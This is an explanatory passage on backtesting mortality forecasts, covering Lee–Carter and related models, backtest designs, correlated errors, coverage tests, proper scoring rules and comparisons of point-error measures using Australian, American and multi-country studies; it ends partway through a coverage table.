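# Backtesting mortality forecasts: point errors, coverage tests and proper scoring rules

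## Death rates, forecasts and how a backtest works

Mortality forecasting projects future death rates from past rates, usually by age, sex and country. Pension systems and life insurers depend on it because the cost of a pension or an annuity depends on how long its holder lives. *Backtesting the Lee-Carter and the Cairns-Blake-Dowd Stochastic Mortality Models* (Maccheroni and Nocito, 2017) reports that Italy's national statistics institute has projected mortality as far as 2065 with the Lee–Carter model, described below, and that the insurers' association bases its annuity calculations on those projections. Fully checking the projections against actual death rates would mean waiting until 2065, so the usual substitute is a backtest, which compares a forecast made only from past data with later data that are already known.

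### What forecasters forecast

The basic quantity is the death rate, which is the number of deaths at a given age in a year divided by the person-years lived at that age. If 200 people aged 70 die in a year in which the population lives 10,000 person-years at that age, the rate is 0.02. Most models use its natural logarithm, here −3.91. Death rates at 90 are hundreds of times those of children, but an error of 0.1 on the log scale means an error of roughly 10% in the rate at either age. Forecasting the logarithm also ensures that the forecast rate is never negative.

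A death rate is not quite a probability. To get the probability q that someone who reaches an age dies within the year, Wilmoth, Andreev and colleagues (2021), in *Methods Protocol for the Human Mortality Database*, use

$$q = \frac{m}{1+(1-a)\,m}$$

where m is the death rate and a is the average fraction of the year lived by those who die in it, which they set to one half at every age except infancy. A rate of 0.02 gives a probability of 0.0198, so at 70 the distinction hardly matters. At a rate of 0.4, typical of extreme old age, the probability is 0.33.

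Demographers calculate life expectancy at birth (e0) from the probabilities of death at every age. They start with 100,000 imaginary newborns, apply each age's probability in turn, add up the years lived and divide by 100,000. No real group of people lives through these rates, since each age's rate comes from people born in a different year. "Life expectancy in 2050" therefore summarizes the death rates of 2050 and doesn't predict how long babies born that year will live. Because life expectancy combines all ages, a forecast whose death rates are too high at 50 and too low at 80 can still give the right life expectancy.

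The usual source of data is the Human Mortality Database, a free collection of death rates and life tables. According to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, one of its sponsors, it covers 41 countries or areas and 9 subpopulations. The database includes only populations with virtually complete death registration and census data, and these are relatively wealthy. A method's performance on them is therefore weak evidence of how well it would forecast mortality in other populations.

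Even these data are imperfect. Where a cell (one age in one year) contains 100 deaths, chance alone moves the observed rate by about 10% either way, and no forecast of the underlying risk can remove that error. At the oldest ages, where deaths are few, Wilmoth and colleagues replace the observed rates in the annual life tables with a fitted logistic curve, always from age 95 and sometimes from 80. A backtest against those tables at age 97 therefore compares the forecast with the output of another model.

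### From one index to a distribution

Lee and Carter published their model in 1992, and most later work either uses it or tries to beat it:

$$\log m_{x,t} = a_x + b_x k_t + e_{x,t}$$

Here a is the average log death rate at age x, k is a single time index that all ages share, b is how strongly age x responds to that index, and e is what is left over. By convention the b's sum to one and the k's to zero. *Identification and Forecasting in Mortality Models* proves that the standard forecast of k leads to the same death rates under any such convention.

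The share of variation that a single index captures depends on the data. Girosi and King (2007), in *Understanding the Lee-Carter Mortality Forecasting Method*, found that one index accounted for 93% of the variation in log death rates from all causes among American men, but only 38% for lung cancer among Swedish men. For all-cause mortality, the index tends to fall steadily. Basellini, Camarda and Booth (2023), reviewing thirty years of work on the method, describe it as "almost invariably linear".

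That steadiness is what makes forecasting easy. Lee and Carter treated k as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by a constant d plus a random shock ξ. Starting from the jump-off year T, the last year of data the forecast may use, the index h years later is

$$k_{T+h} = k_T + h\,d + (\xi_{T+1} + \dots + \xi_{T+h})$$

The number h is the horizon. The point forecast sets all future shocks to zero, so it is a straight line. If yearly shocks are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, their sum over h years has standard deviation σ√h, which sets the width of the forecast interval.

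The course notes *The Lee-Carter Model* (2017) give, for the United States, a drift of −0.365 a year, shocks with a standard deviation of 0.652, and an index of −11.05 in 1989. For 2050, 61 years later, the point forecast is −11.05 − 61 × 0.365, or about −33.3, with a standard deviation of 0.652 × √61, or 5.09. A 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with probability 0.95, extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the forecast, from −43.3 to −23.3. Using the life table, the point forecast converts to a life expectancy of 84.3 years, and the interval's limits convert to 80.7 and 87.7 years.

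The same calculation gives a full predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to all possible outcomes. The index in 2050 has a normal distribution, so the log death rate at each age does too. For an age group with a response b of 0.05, the log rate has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the 95% interval for the rate runs from 39% below its median to 65% above. The distribution of life expectancy has no such simple formula, so forecasters simulate it. In a typical procedure, *Stochastic mortality forecasts for Bangladesh* draws some 500 possible futures for the time component, computes life expectancy in each, and takes the interval from the percentiles.

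All of this treats the drift as known. Girosi and King note that the standard errors would be larger if they included estimation uncertainty, and their formula for the variance of the drift gives the size of the increase. The error from estimating the drift grows in proportion to h, while the error from the shocks grows in proportion to √h. When the horizon is as long as the fitting period, the two contribute equally to the forecast variance, and an interval that ignores the drift's uncertainty should be about 1.4 times as wide as it is.

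### Four ways to run a backtest

To backtest a model, a forecaster chooses a jump-off year, fits the model only to data up to that year, forecasts the later years, and compares the forecasts with the observed death rates.

Hiding the later years properly is hard. In an example from the American course notes, a 1989 forecast was slightly too optimistic about 2013 death rates between ages 20 and 50, and starting from the actual 1989 rates instead of the long-run average profile fixed most of the problem. The change is sensible, but anyone who adopts it because it improves the 2013 comparison has in effect fitted the model to 2013 and needs another year to test it. Data revisions also leak information, because population estimates for the years between two censuses can draw on the later census, which a forecaster working at the time did not have.

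The choice of jump-off year affects both the level and the slope of the forecast. Girosi and King show that the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values of the index. Suppose a 55-year series ends in an unusually healthy year that puts the index one unit too low. The forecast starts one unit too low and then falls too fast by 1/54 of a unit a year, so after thirty years it is 1.56 units too low. This is a good reason to repeat the test from several jump-off years. The table applies four designs to the Italian data for 1975–2014. Maccheroni and Nocito ran three of them; the expanding-window row adapts their five-year design by keeping 1975 as the first year throughout.

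| Design | First test (fit → forecast) | Second test | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split | 1975–1994 → 1995–2014 | none | none |
| Expanding window | 1975–1994 → 1995–1999 | 1975–1999 → 2000–2004 | 1975–2009 → 2010–2014 |
| Fixed-length rolling window | 1975–1994 → 1995–1999 | 1980–1999 → 2000–2004 | 1990–2009 → 2010–2014 |
| Shrinking horizon | 1975–1994 → 1995–2014 | 1976–1995 → 1996–2014 | 1993–2012 → 2013–2014 |

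A single split takes little computation and allows a long horizon, but the results depend on one jump-off year. Booth, Hyndman and colleagues used one in *Lee-Carter mortality forecasting*, holding back data for 1986–2000 from ten developed countries to compare five variants of the method.

Expanding and fixed-length windows are both used in rolling-origin backtests, in which the forecaster moves the jump-off year forward and refits the model each time. An expanding window keeps all the old data, while a fixed-length window drops the oldest years as it moves. Dropping them helps if mortality used to change differently, but hurts if the model needs more data.

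Researchers often expand the fitting window one year at a time and group the errors by horizon, which leaves the fewest errors to evaluate at the long horizons that pension planners care about. *Interpretable models for forecasting high-dimensional functional time series* (2026) first fits Japanese regional data for 1975–2013, and the data end in 2023. That gives ten forecasts one year ahead, nine two years ahead, and so on down to one forecast ten years ahead. *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries* (2025) has twenty test years, which give twenty one-year forecasts per series but still only one twenty-year forecast.

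In a shrinking-horizon design every forecast ends in the same year, so a later jump-off year also means a shorter forecast. Maccheroni and Nocito call their version "rolling fixed-length" because the fitting period always lasts twenty years, but the forecast period shrinks from twenty years to two. *Lifespan Disparity as an Additional Indicator for Evaluating Mortality Forecasts* also uses a shrinking horizon, with fits ending in 1975, 1980, 1985 and 1990, all projected to 2009. If the 1990 fit does best, the design can't show whether this is because its jump-off year is better or because its horizon is fifteen years shorter than that of the 1975 fit.

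### Why thousands of cells may hold few tests

Backtests produce many comparisons. The shrinking-horizon design in the table has 19 jump-off years, with 209 forecast years in total. With 34 ages (57 to 90) and two sexes, that makes 14,212 cells, but they all come from the same twenty calendar years in Italy.

Under a random walk, errors in different cells can share many of the same shocks. The error of a ten-year forecast from 1994 is the sum of the shocks of 1995–2004, plus any error from the drift. The error of one from 1995 contains the shocks of 1996–2005. Nine of the ten shocks are the same, so the two errors have a correlation of 0.9 even if the drift is known exactly. Ten-year forecasts share no shocks only if their jump-off years are at least ten years apart, so twenty test years allow two such forecasts.

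Weekly data have the same problem. *Mortality Forecasting under Climate Risk* (2025) uses ten 78-week test windows starting 8 weeks apart, so neighbouring windows share 70 weeks. The windows contain 780 forecast weeks in total but cover only 150 distinct weeks, fewer than two non-overlapping windows would. The paper acknowledges that such tests have limited relevance for long-term projections.

Forecast errors are also correlated across ages. In the Lee–Carter model, an error in the index affects every age in proportion to b, so if mortality falls faster than forecast, it does so at nearly every age. Suppose the model is exactly right and the leftover term is negligible. In any one forecast year, all 34 ages fall inside their 95% intervals if the index falls inside its own, and all fall outside if it doesn't. The share of ages inside their intervals is therefore 100% with probability 0.95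 and 0% with probability 0.05. Real data are less extreme because mortality at each age also has movements that the index doesn't capture. Some of these are cohort effects, which follow people born in the same years as they grow older. Maccheroni and Nocito suspect one among Italians born during the First World War. A cohort effect correlates errors along a diagonal of the age-by-year table, such as those for age 60 in 1977 and age 61 in 1978.

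There is no standard correction for this. A reasonable approach is to use the number of jump-off years whose forecast periods do not overlap, rather than the number of cells, as the rough sample size of the backtest.

### Calibration, sharpness and proper scores

In principle, a point forecast is easy to judge by its distance from the outcome. A forecast distribution is harder to judge, because we cannot tell from a single outcome whether a stated probability, such as 95%, was right.

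One requirement is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For intervals, this means comparing nominal coverage, the stated probability, with empirical coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside. Clark (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Mortality*, reports 93.7% empirical coverage for nominal 95% intervals in a test from six jump-off years. That is close, but Clark also used cross-validation performance to calibrate the intervals, which may explain some of the agreement.

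A forecaster can easily achieve the right coverage with uninformative intervals. For example, a forecaster asked for 100 intervals for life expectancy at the 95% level could state "between 0 and 150 years" for 95 of them and "between 200 and 201 years" for the other five. Exactly 95 outcomes would fall inside, matching the target, although the intervals contain no information about mortality. A milder version occurs in practice when intervals that are too wide at some ages and too narrow at others average out to 95% coverage.

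A forecast should be as sharp as possible while still being calibrated. Sharpness is the narrowness of a predictive distribution, whatever the outcome. It is no use by itself, since anyone can state a narrow interval in the wrong place. *A penalized distributed lag non-linear Lee-Carter framework for regional weekly mortality forecasting* (2025) compares six models. Coverage was close to 95% for most models and age groups, so it did little to separate them. The evaluation also uses the interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the interval's width.

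The interval score is an example of a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the distribution the outcome really has. Write S(F, y) for the score of forecast F when the outcome is y, with lower scores better. The rule is proper if, for every true distribution G and every alternative F,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(G,Y) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(F,Y)$$

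It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F is G.

Plausible scores can fail this test. Suppose life expectancy will rise next year with probability 0.7, and the score is the absolute gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a rise and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. A forecaster who states 0.7 has an expected score of 0.42, while one who states 1 has an expected score of 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. With the squared gap, the expected scores are 0.21 and 0.30, so the honest forecast does better.

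However, the inequality holds only on average. Under the squared score, the forecaster who claims certainty still beats the honest one whenever life expectancy rises, which is 70% of the time. The honest forecaster scores better over many independent years but may well score worse over two or three.

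## Point errors: thirty-year forecasts for Australia

Most backtests score only the point forecast, a single number such as a life expectancy of 81.5 years, and ignore the distribution around it. The error is the forecast f minus the observed value y. There are four common ways to turn n errors into one figure:

$$\text{bias}=\frac1n\sum_i (f_i-y_i)\qquad \text{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_i |f_i-y_i|$$

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i (f_i-y_i)^2}\qquad \text{MAPE}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_i \frac{|f_i-y_i|}{y_i}$$

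The bias, or mean error, is positive if forecasts are too high on average. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, regardless of direction. The root mean squared error (RMSE) also disregards direction but gives large misses extra weight. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages the misses as percentages of the outcomes. If four forecasts of life expectancy miss by +1, +1, −1 and −5 years, the bias is −1 year, the MAE is 2 years and the RMSE is 2.65 years.

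The choice of error formula can matter less than the choice of quantity to compare. Grossman and Wilson (2025), in *A Practitioner-Oriented Evaluation of Mortality Forecasting Methods*, used absolute errors for death rates, life expectancy at birth, life expectancy at 65 and total deaths. The ranking of the models changed with the quantity.

### Twelve forecasts, four targets

The test covers Australian men and women from birth to age 105 and over. Grossman and Wilson forecast thirty years ahead from jump-off years of 1950, 1960, 1970, 1980 and 1990, using data from 1921 up to each jump-off year. They wanted models that a working demographer could run, so they took eight from two free software packages, mostly with default settings, and wrote a ninth as a benchmark.

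Four of the nine are Lee–Carter models: the standard version, one that picks its own fitting period, one that fits death counts with a Poisson distribution, and the Booth–Maindonald–Smith variant, which picks its fitting period by a different rule and adjusts the time index to the age distribution of deaths. The coherent functional model forecasts men and women together so that their rates don't drift apart. The age–period–cohort model gives all ages the same time trend and adds a term for year of birth, so it can follow cohort effects:

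$$\log m_{x,t} = \alpha_x + \kappa_t + \gamma_{t-x}$$

The Plat model also has a cohort term, plus extra time indexes that let younger and older ages improve at different speeds. The Cairns–Blake–Dowd model has no cohort term and no age profile. It makes the logit of the probability of death a straight line in age, with a level and a slope that change over time:

$$\log\frac{q_{x,t}}{1-q_{x,t}} = \kappa^{(1)}_t + \kappa^{(2)}_t\,(x-\bar x)$$

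The benchmark extrapolates the log rate at each age separately, without letting men's rates fall below women's or letting rates fall with age after 15. The last three forecasts are simple averages, two of which each combine three models from one package, while the third combines five models overall.

Total deaths are hard to forecast because they depend on death rates and on the number of people alive at each age, which in turn depends on births and migration. Grossman and Wilson avoid this problem with what they call a pseudo-projection. Starting from the population at the jump-off year, they apply the forecast death rates, move the survivors up a year in age, add the births and net migration that actually occurred, and repeat. Any error in total deaths then comes from the forecast death rates.

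The method sensibly weights errors by the number of people they affect, but errors in death rates can then partly cancel out over time. Suppose 10,000 men have a constant yearly risk of death of 8% and a model forecasts 10%. In the first year the model gives 1,000 deaths instead of 800, which is 25% too many. But it also leaves fewer men alive, so the excess shrinks every year. Forecast and actual deaths are almost equal in the eleventh year, and from the twelfth the model gives too few. In a real population new people keep reaching old age, so the errors cancel only partly, but a small error in deaths at a long horizon still doesn't guarantee that the rates were right.

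The table gives absolute errors averaged over the five jump-off years. The first three columns of results are for men, and total deaths are for both sexes.

| Model | Death rates, 10 years | Life expectancy at birth, 10 years | Life expectancy at 65, 10 years | Total deaths, 10 years | Total deaths, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolative benchmark | 0.021 | 1.43 | 0.85 | 7.54% | 14.22% |
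| Lee–Carter, standard | 0.053 | 1.48 | 1.21 | 8.18% | 18.55% |
| Lee–Carter, own fitting period | 0.036 | 1.79 | 0.73 | 7.72% | 17.92% |
| Lee–Carter, Poisson | 0.035 | 1.78 | 1.23 | 9.25% | 19.35% |
| Booth–Maindonald–Smith | 0.042 | 1.46 | 0.97 | 6.80% | 16.46% |
| Coherent functional | 0.025 | 1.65 | 0.87 | 9.38% | 19.02% |
| Age–period–cohort | 0.020 | 1.27 | 0.72 | 6.30% | 7.67% |
| Cairns–Blake–Dowd | 0.020 | 1.87 | 1.13 | 15.32% | 29.75% |
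| Plat | 0.020 | 1.81 | 1.04 | 7.76% | 22.87% |
| Average, first package | 0.038 | 1.53 | 1.01 | 8.18% | 18.10% |
| Average, second package | 0.018 | 1.63 | 1.00 | 7.39% | 13.60% |
| Average of five models | 0.022 | 1.52 | 0.94 | 7.36% | 15.10% |

At ten years, Cairns–Blake–Dowd ties for the second-smallest error in men's death rates but has the largest error in their life expectancy. The standard Lee–Carter model has the largest rate error for men but the fourth-smallest life expectancy error. For women, Cairns–Blake–Dowd has the smallest rate error of the twelve models (0.013) and the second-largest life expectancy error (1.70 years).

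### Why the rankings change

Errors at ages above 100 explain this. The online appendix gives men's ten-year errors for 106 age groups, and for the standard Lee–Carter model the seven oldest groups account for about 82% of the total. The model's average error in the oldest group is 1.10. Since Grossman and Wilson capped observed rates at 1, the model must sometimes have forecast rates above 1 there. Hardly anyone lives to these ages, so the errors barely affect life expectancy. The observed rates are also a poor standard for judging forecasts, because so few people are alive at 105 that some rates were zero or undefined, and Grossman and Wilson had to fill these in from neighbouring cells.

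Cairns–Blake–Dowd does much better above age 100 and worse at almost all the ages that matter for life expectancy. Summed over the sixty youngest age groups, its errors are 2.2 times those of the standard Lee–Carter model. Cairns, Blake and Dowd designed it for ages 60 and over, where the logit of the death probability is close to a straight line. The logit is not close to straight over the full age range, because mortality is high at birth, falls to a minimum in childhood and then rises. The model's average error in the infant death rate is 0.0139. Each infant death loses about 70 years of life, so that error alone can change life expectancy by almost a year. Grossman and Wilson knew they were using the model outside its range and left it out of their averages.

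The standard Lee–Carter model already misses men's life expectancy by an average of 0.73 years one year ahead, more than any other model, although life expectancy changes little in a year. A likely cause is that the fitted rates in the jump-off year differ from the observed ones. *Comparing strategies for matching mortality forecasts to the most recently observed data* (Stoeldraijer, van Duin and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect for life expectancy at 65 in eight European countries. Starting from the model's fitted rates gave average errors of 0.28 years one year ahead and 0.38 five years ahead, compared with 0.12 and 0.22 when starting from the last observed rates. Averaging the last five observed years was less accurate than using the last one but made successive forecasts more stable. Point errors don't measure this stability, but it matters where a government ties the retirement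 age to the latest forecast.

The benefit of averaging models also depends on the target. At any age, the absolute error of an average can't exceed the mean of its members' absolute errors, and it is smaller only if some members are too high and others too low. The three models in the second package's average have a mean rate error of 0.025, compared with 0.018 for the average itself. For life expectancy, the corresponding errors are 1.62 and 1.63 years, which suggests that the three models usually missed in the same direction.

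Life expectancy can hide forecast errors, because errors at different ages can cancel. *Lifespan Disparity as an Additional Indicator for Evaluating Mortality Forecasts* gives the example of a Lee–Carter forecast for Japanese women from 1990. Its MAPE was 0.2% for life expectancy but 8.7% for lifespan disparity, the average number of years of life lost at death, which measures how much lifespans vary. Percentage errors in life expectancy also look small because the base is large. An error of 1% on 82 years is 0.8 years, roughly what a rich country gains in four or five years.

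### How much the Australian ranking proves

Over thirty years, the age–period–cohort model is much more accurate than the others. Its error in men's life expectancy is 1.90 years, against 3.26 for the next best model, and its error in total deaths is little more than half the second-smallest. This may be because it captures cohort effects, as Grossman and Wilson suggest, but the Plat model also has a cohort term, and its error in total deaths is the second-largest.

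The errors by jump-off year suggest another explanation, that the age–period–cohort model may have done well because it projected fast improvement. Australian men's life expectancy fell from 67.95 years in 1960 to 67.43 in 1970, then rose to 76.95 by 2000. The model's ten-year forecast was the worst of the twelve from 1960, missing by 2.93 years, and the best from 1970, missing by 1.53. Any model that projected fast improvement would produce this pattern, with or without cohort effects. The thirty-year forecasts from 1970 missed by 3.37 years for the age–period–cohort model, 7.70 for standard Lee–Carter and 10.03 for the Lee–Carter version with an automatically selected fitting period. Since the actual gain was 9.5 years, that last model almost certainly forecast a slight decline.

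The ten-year forecast periods don't overlap, so they provide five separate tests. At thirty years, at most two of the five periods don't overlap, for example 1951–1980 and 1981–2010, and both come from one country. The poor result for Cairns–Blake–Dowd is convincing because a clear mechanism explains it. The age–period–cohort model's lead is less convincing.

Grossman and Wilson also argue that total deaths reveal problems that other measures miss, citing the Plat model. Its thirty-year error in men's death rates is only 0.023, second-best of the twelve, but its error in total deaths is 22.87%, which they attribute largely to women aged 22–58. The problem was also visible in life expectancy, though not in death rates. The model's thirty-year error in men's life expectancy was 4.73 years, larger than any except Cairns–Blake–Dowd's.

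### Raw rates, log rates and age weights

The oldest ages dominate the MAE and the mean squared error because both are computed from raw rates. If a forecast is 10% too high at ages 40 and 90, the error is 0.0001 at 40, where the rate is about 0.001, and 0.02 at 90, where the rate is about 0.2. The error at 90 counts 200 times as much in the MAE and 40,000 times as much in the mean squared error. On the log scale, both errors are 0.095.

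Researchers have not settled on one error measure. *A Dirichlet-Multinomial-Poisson framework for the coherent analysis and forecast of cause-specific mortality* (2026) uses the MAE and RMSE of log rates. *Dynamic Mortality Forecasting via Mixed-Frequency State-Space Models* (2026) uses percentage errors of raw rates, averaged over ages. *Zero-Shot Forecasting Mortality Rates* (2025), which compares 13 models in 50 countries, uses a symmetric percentage error that scales each error by both the forecast and the outcome. All three measures weight ages more evenly than raw errors do.

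*Mortality Modeling and Forecasting with the Actuaries Climate Index* (2025) includes the percentage error of log rates, a measure that is hard to defend. A 10% miss in the rate counts as an error of 1.4% when the rate is 0.001 (log −6.91) but 5.9% when it is 0.2 (log −1.61). The score also depends on the units. If rates are expressed per 1,000 people, the 0.001 rate at age 40 becomes 1, its log is zero, and the percentage error is infinite.

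Plain log errors have the opposite problem to raw errors, because they give age 10 as much weight as age 80. Few children die, so their rates are noisy and a large log error may mean only a handful of deaths. In Clark's test of the MDMx model, relative errors were largest at ages 5–14 and smallest from 70 up, even though almost all deaths occur at older ages.

One solution is to weight the log errors. Clark (2026), in *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space*, weights each age by survivorship, the share of a life table's newborns who reach that age, so errors at 105 count for almost nothing. On 1.66 million test points, Clark's method had a weighted MAE of 0.424, against 1.143 for a reimplementation of the United Nations approach, which forecasts life expectancy first and derives death rates from it. The UN-style method forecast death rates less accurately even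 at short horizons, where its life expectancy forecasts were more accurate than Clark's.

Other weights suit other purposes. The pseudo-projection weights errors by population, which expresses them in deaths. Poisson deviance, a score for death counts, accounts for how noisy each count is. For an annuity provider, errors at ages over 65 matter most, and the choice of weights can change which model ranks best. In the Australian table, the Lee–Carter model with an automatically chosen fitting period has the third-largest error for life expectancy at birth but the second-smallest for life expectancy at 65.

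### The forecast that each measure favours

A forecaster with a full predictive distribution still has to choose which single number to report, and the best choice depends on the error measure. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows this with a simulated asset price that is usually near zero and occasionally jumps. One forecaster knows the process and reports the true mean each day. Another, the "pessimist", always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the informed forecaster has the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and a much lower percentage error.

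The expected squared error is smallest when the forecast is the mean of the distribution, and the expected absolute error is smallest when it is the median. The mean and median can be far apart in a skewed distribution. The percentage error divides the absolute error by the outcome, so a miss of a given size counts more when the outcome is low, and the best forecast is below the median. Gneiting shows that this forecast is the median of an adjusted distribution whose density is proportional to f(y)/y, where f is the original density.

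For death rates this is easy to work out. If the log rate is normal with standard deviation σ, the rate is lognormal, and with M as its median the three best forecasts are

$$\text{squared error: } M e^{\sigma^2/2}\qquad \text{absolute error: } M\qquad \text{percentage error: } M e^{-\sigma^2}$$

With σ = 0.3, the mean is 4.6% above the median, and the value that minimises expected percentage error is 8.6% below it. If the median is 0.0200, the best forecast is 0.0209 for squared error, 0.0200 for absolute error and 0.0183 for percentage error. The expected percentage error is 23.6% for a forecast of 0.0183, 24.7% for the median and 26.1% for the mean. So a ranking by MAPE slightly favours models that forecast death rates too low, whether or not they model mortality better.

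The effect is small at short horizons but grows with the horizon and in small populations. Using the American Lee–Carter figures from the previous section and an age response of 0.05, σ is about 0.10 after ten years, and the best forecasts differ from the median by about 1% or less. On the log scale, squared and absolute error have the same best forecast, because a normal distribution has the same mean and median. A Lee–Carter point forecast sets future shocks to zero, which gives the median death rate, so log errors suit it, but an insurer who wants expected claims needs the mean.

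Gneiting proves that a weight depending on the outcome changes which forecast is best. A weight set in advance for each age doesn't, because it multiplies every possible forecast's score at that age by the same amount.

### What absolute errors hide

Grossman and Wilson report errors without their signs, so their tables don't show which models were too pessimistic. The MDMx test shows how much the sign can matter. Clark forecast life expectancy at birth for the populations in the Human Mortality Database, up to 15 years ahead from six jump-off years between 1960 and 2010. The comparison includes Lee–Carter and the Hyndman–Ullah method, which smooths the rates and uses six time components where Lee–Carter uses one. All figures are in years, and the last column is calculated from the RMSE and the bias.

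| Method | MAE | RMSE | Bias | Standard deviation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDMx | 1.44 | 1.80 | +0.35 | 1.77 |
| Hyndman–Ullah | 1.44 | 1.86 | −0.66 | 1.73 |
| Lee–Carter | 1.74 | 2.14 | −1.18 | 1.79 |

MDMx and Hyndman–Ullah have the same MAE, but MDMx tends to overestimate life expectancy and Hyndman–Ullah tends to underestimate it. Forecasts that were too low contribute (MAE − bias)/2 to the MAE. For Lee–Carter that is 1.46 of 1.74 years, or 84%. The share is 73% for Hyndman–Ullah and 38% for MDMx. This difference matters to pension funds, which run short of money when people live longer than forecast.

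The squared RMSE is the squared bias plus the variance of the errors, which gives the last column. The errors of the three methods vary almost equally, so nearly all of Lee–Carter's disadvantage comes from its forecasts being consistently too low.

Adding 1.18 years to the next Lee–Carter forecast may not correct it, because biases change. The bias of MDMx was +1.88 years from 1980, −0.16 from 1990 and −0.96 from 2000. Subtracting the 1980 bias from the 2000 forecasts would have made them almost three years too low on average. Clark attributes the large errors from 1970 and 1980 to the rapid pace of mortality decline at the time. That seems inconsistent with the positive sign of the errors, since a model that misses an acceleration should forecast too low a life expectancy. The stagnation of life expectancy in Eastern Europe seems a likelier cause.

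Bias matters more at longer horizons. In the flow-field test, with forecasts up to 50 years ahead, Lee–Carter had the smallest MAE of four methods, at 3.82 years, but its bias was −3.21 years. By the same arithmetic, 92% of its error came from forecasts that were too low. The new method had a slightly larger MAE, 4.10 years, but a bias of only +1.06 years. The better choice depends on whether the user can tolerate error that is nearly all in one direction.

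Point errors, even with their signs, leave out the forecaster's stated uncertainty. The MDMx 95% intervals contained 86.9% of outcomes before Clark widened them by a factor of 1.57, and 93.7% afterward. The widening didn't change the point forecasts, so the MAE is 1.44 years in both cases.

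## Coverage tests: the Lee–Carter method on United States data

The simplest check on a forecaster's stated uncertainty is to count how many outcomes fell inside the prediction intervals. The best-known count for a mortality model comes from Ronald Lee, who co-invented the Lee–Carter method, and Timothy Miller. In *Evaluating the performance of the lee-carter method for forecasting mortality*, Lee and Miller (2001) reconstructed the forecasts the method would have produced for the United States had it been in use since about 1920. Each forecast used data from 1900 up to its jump-off year and ran to 1998. Moving the jump-off year forward one year at a time gave roughly 3,000 pairs of interval and outcome, at horizons from one year to nearly eighty.

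Actual life expectancy at birth fell inside the 95% interval 97% of the time. Lee (2004), in *Quantifying Our Ignorance*, wrote that the method's probability distributions would have described its errors quite well. That is fair on average, but Lee and Miller also found that the intervals were too wide up to 40 years ahead and too narrow beyond 50 years.

### How opposite faults make a good average

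About three quarters of the 3,000 pairs have horizons of 40 years or less, and only about 13% have horizons over 50 years. Suppose the intervals contained every outcome up to 40 years ahead and 95% of outcomes 41 to 50 years ahead. Overall coverage would then be 97% even if the intervals contained only about 81% of outcomes beyond 50 years. For a pension planner looking sixty years ahead, outcomes would fall outside the intervals almost four times as often as the nominal 5%, although the model's overall coverage looks slightly cautious.

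The two faults probably have different causes. Yearly shocks dominate the uncertainty at short horizons, and a model fitted to the early twentieth century, including the 1918 influenza pandemic, can easily overstate the size of later shocks. At long horizons, error in the estimated drift matters more. If the drift is estimated from 20 yearly changes, its error contributes three times as much variance to a 60-year forecast as the shocks do, so an interval that allows only for shocks is half as wide as it should be. Even an interval that includes this error assumes that the true drift never changes.

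But the evidence for the long-horizon fault is limited. Every forecast more than 50 years ahead has a jump-off year before 1948 and an outcome between 1971 and 1998, so all the pairs, however many, test the same stretch of American history.

### Under-projected gains and the comparison with Social Security

The Lee–Carter forecasts also tended to understate gains in life expectancy, which Lee and Miller attribute partly to a change in the age pattern of mortality decline. Early in the twentieth century, death rates fell much faster among children than among the old. Later, the decline among children mattered less because so few were dying, and the decline among the old sped up. The model fixes each age's response to the mortality index, so a forecast from 1930 keeps projecting rapid gains for children and slow ones for everyone else.

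The Social Security Administration's published forecasts understated the gains by more than the Lee–Carter method did, and the gap between the two approaches persisted. *Literature Review of Long-Term Mortality Projections* lists a life expectancy of 82.7 years in 2070 from the Social Security Trustees' 2004 report and 86.2 years in 2075 from Lee and Miller. The later target date probably explains less than one year of that 3.5-year difference.

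Social Security's forecasters worked in real time, whereas Lee and Carter designed their model after seeing that its index had fallen almost in a straight line from 1900 to 1989. A test on 1921–1998 therefore covers mostly years that had already influenced the choice of model, which weakens the historical comparison. Lee and Miller found that forecasts of 1998 made after 1945 always missed by less than two years, but this result is also limited because it involves about fifty forecasts of a single outcome.

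The comparison also had to rely on point errors, because Social Security attached no probabilities to its high and low projections, which left no nominal coverage to compare with the empirical coverage. Lee uses the 1992 projections to show how little such ranges can mean. They allowed ±34% for the population under 20, ±20% for ages 20–64 and ±9% for those 65 and over, but only ±5% for the ratio of the young and old to the middle group. The ratio's range was so narrow because the high and low scenarios combined assumptions about births and deaths in a way that made errors in the ratio cancel.

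### Sixteen countries and a second model

Meseguer (2008), in *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates*, Social Security Administration Working Paper 111, applied the same idea to 16 countries and checked death rates as well as life expectancy. The data combine both sexes and cover 21 age groups. The first fitting window ends in 1979 in every country, so the first year forecast is 1980, which Meseguer calls the initial jump-off year. The window then expands one year at a time, and the outcomes end between 2002 and 2004. For most countries this gives 276 forecasts at horizons of 1 to 23 years, 23 of them one year ahead. Meseguer simulated 20,000 futures for each forecast and used the 5th and 95th percentiles as the bounds of a 90% interval.

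The Lee–Carter version starts from the last observed death rates. Its competitor, a first-order autoregression or AR(1), models the yearly percentage improvement r in each age group's death rate separately:

$$r_{x,t} = c_x + \phi_x\, r_{x,t-1} + \varepsilon_{x,t}$$

Each year's improvement depends on the previous year's, through φ, and on a random shock. The simulation draws the shocks for all ages together, using their past correlations. Each age group has its own volatility in this model, whereas Lee–Carter has one source of uncertainty for all ages. The two models' point forecasts were about equally accurate in most countries, but their intervals were very different.

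| Country | Life expectancy: Lee–Carter coverage | Life expectancy: AR(1) coverage | Death rates at 65+: Lee–Carter coverage | Death rates at 65+: AR(1) coverage | AR(1) interval width at 65+, relative to Lee–Carter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 99.8% | 99.8% | 75.6% | 83.0% | 1.4 |
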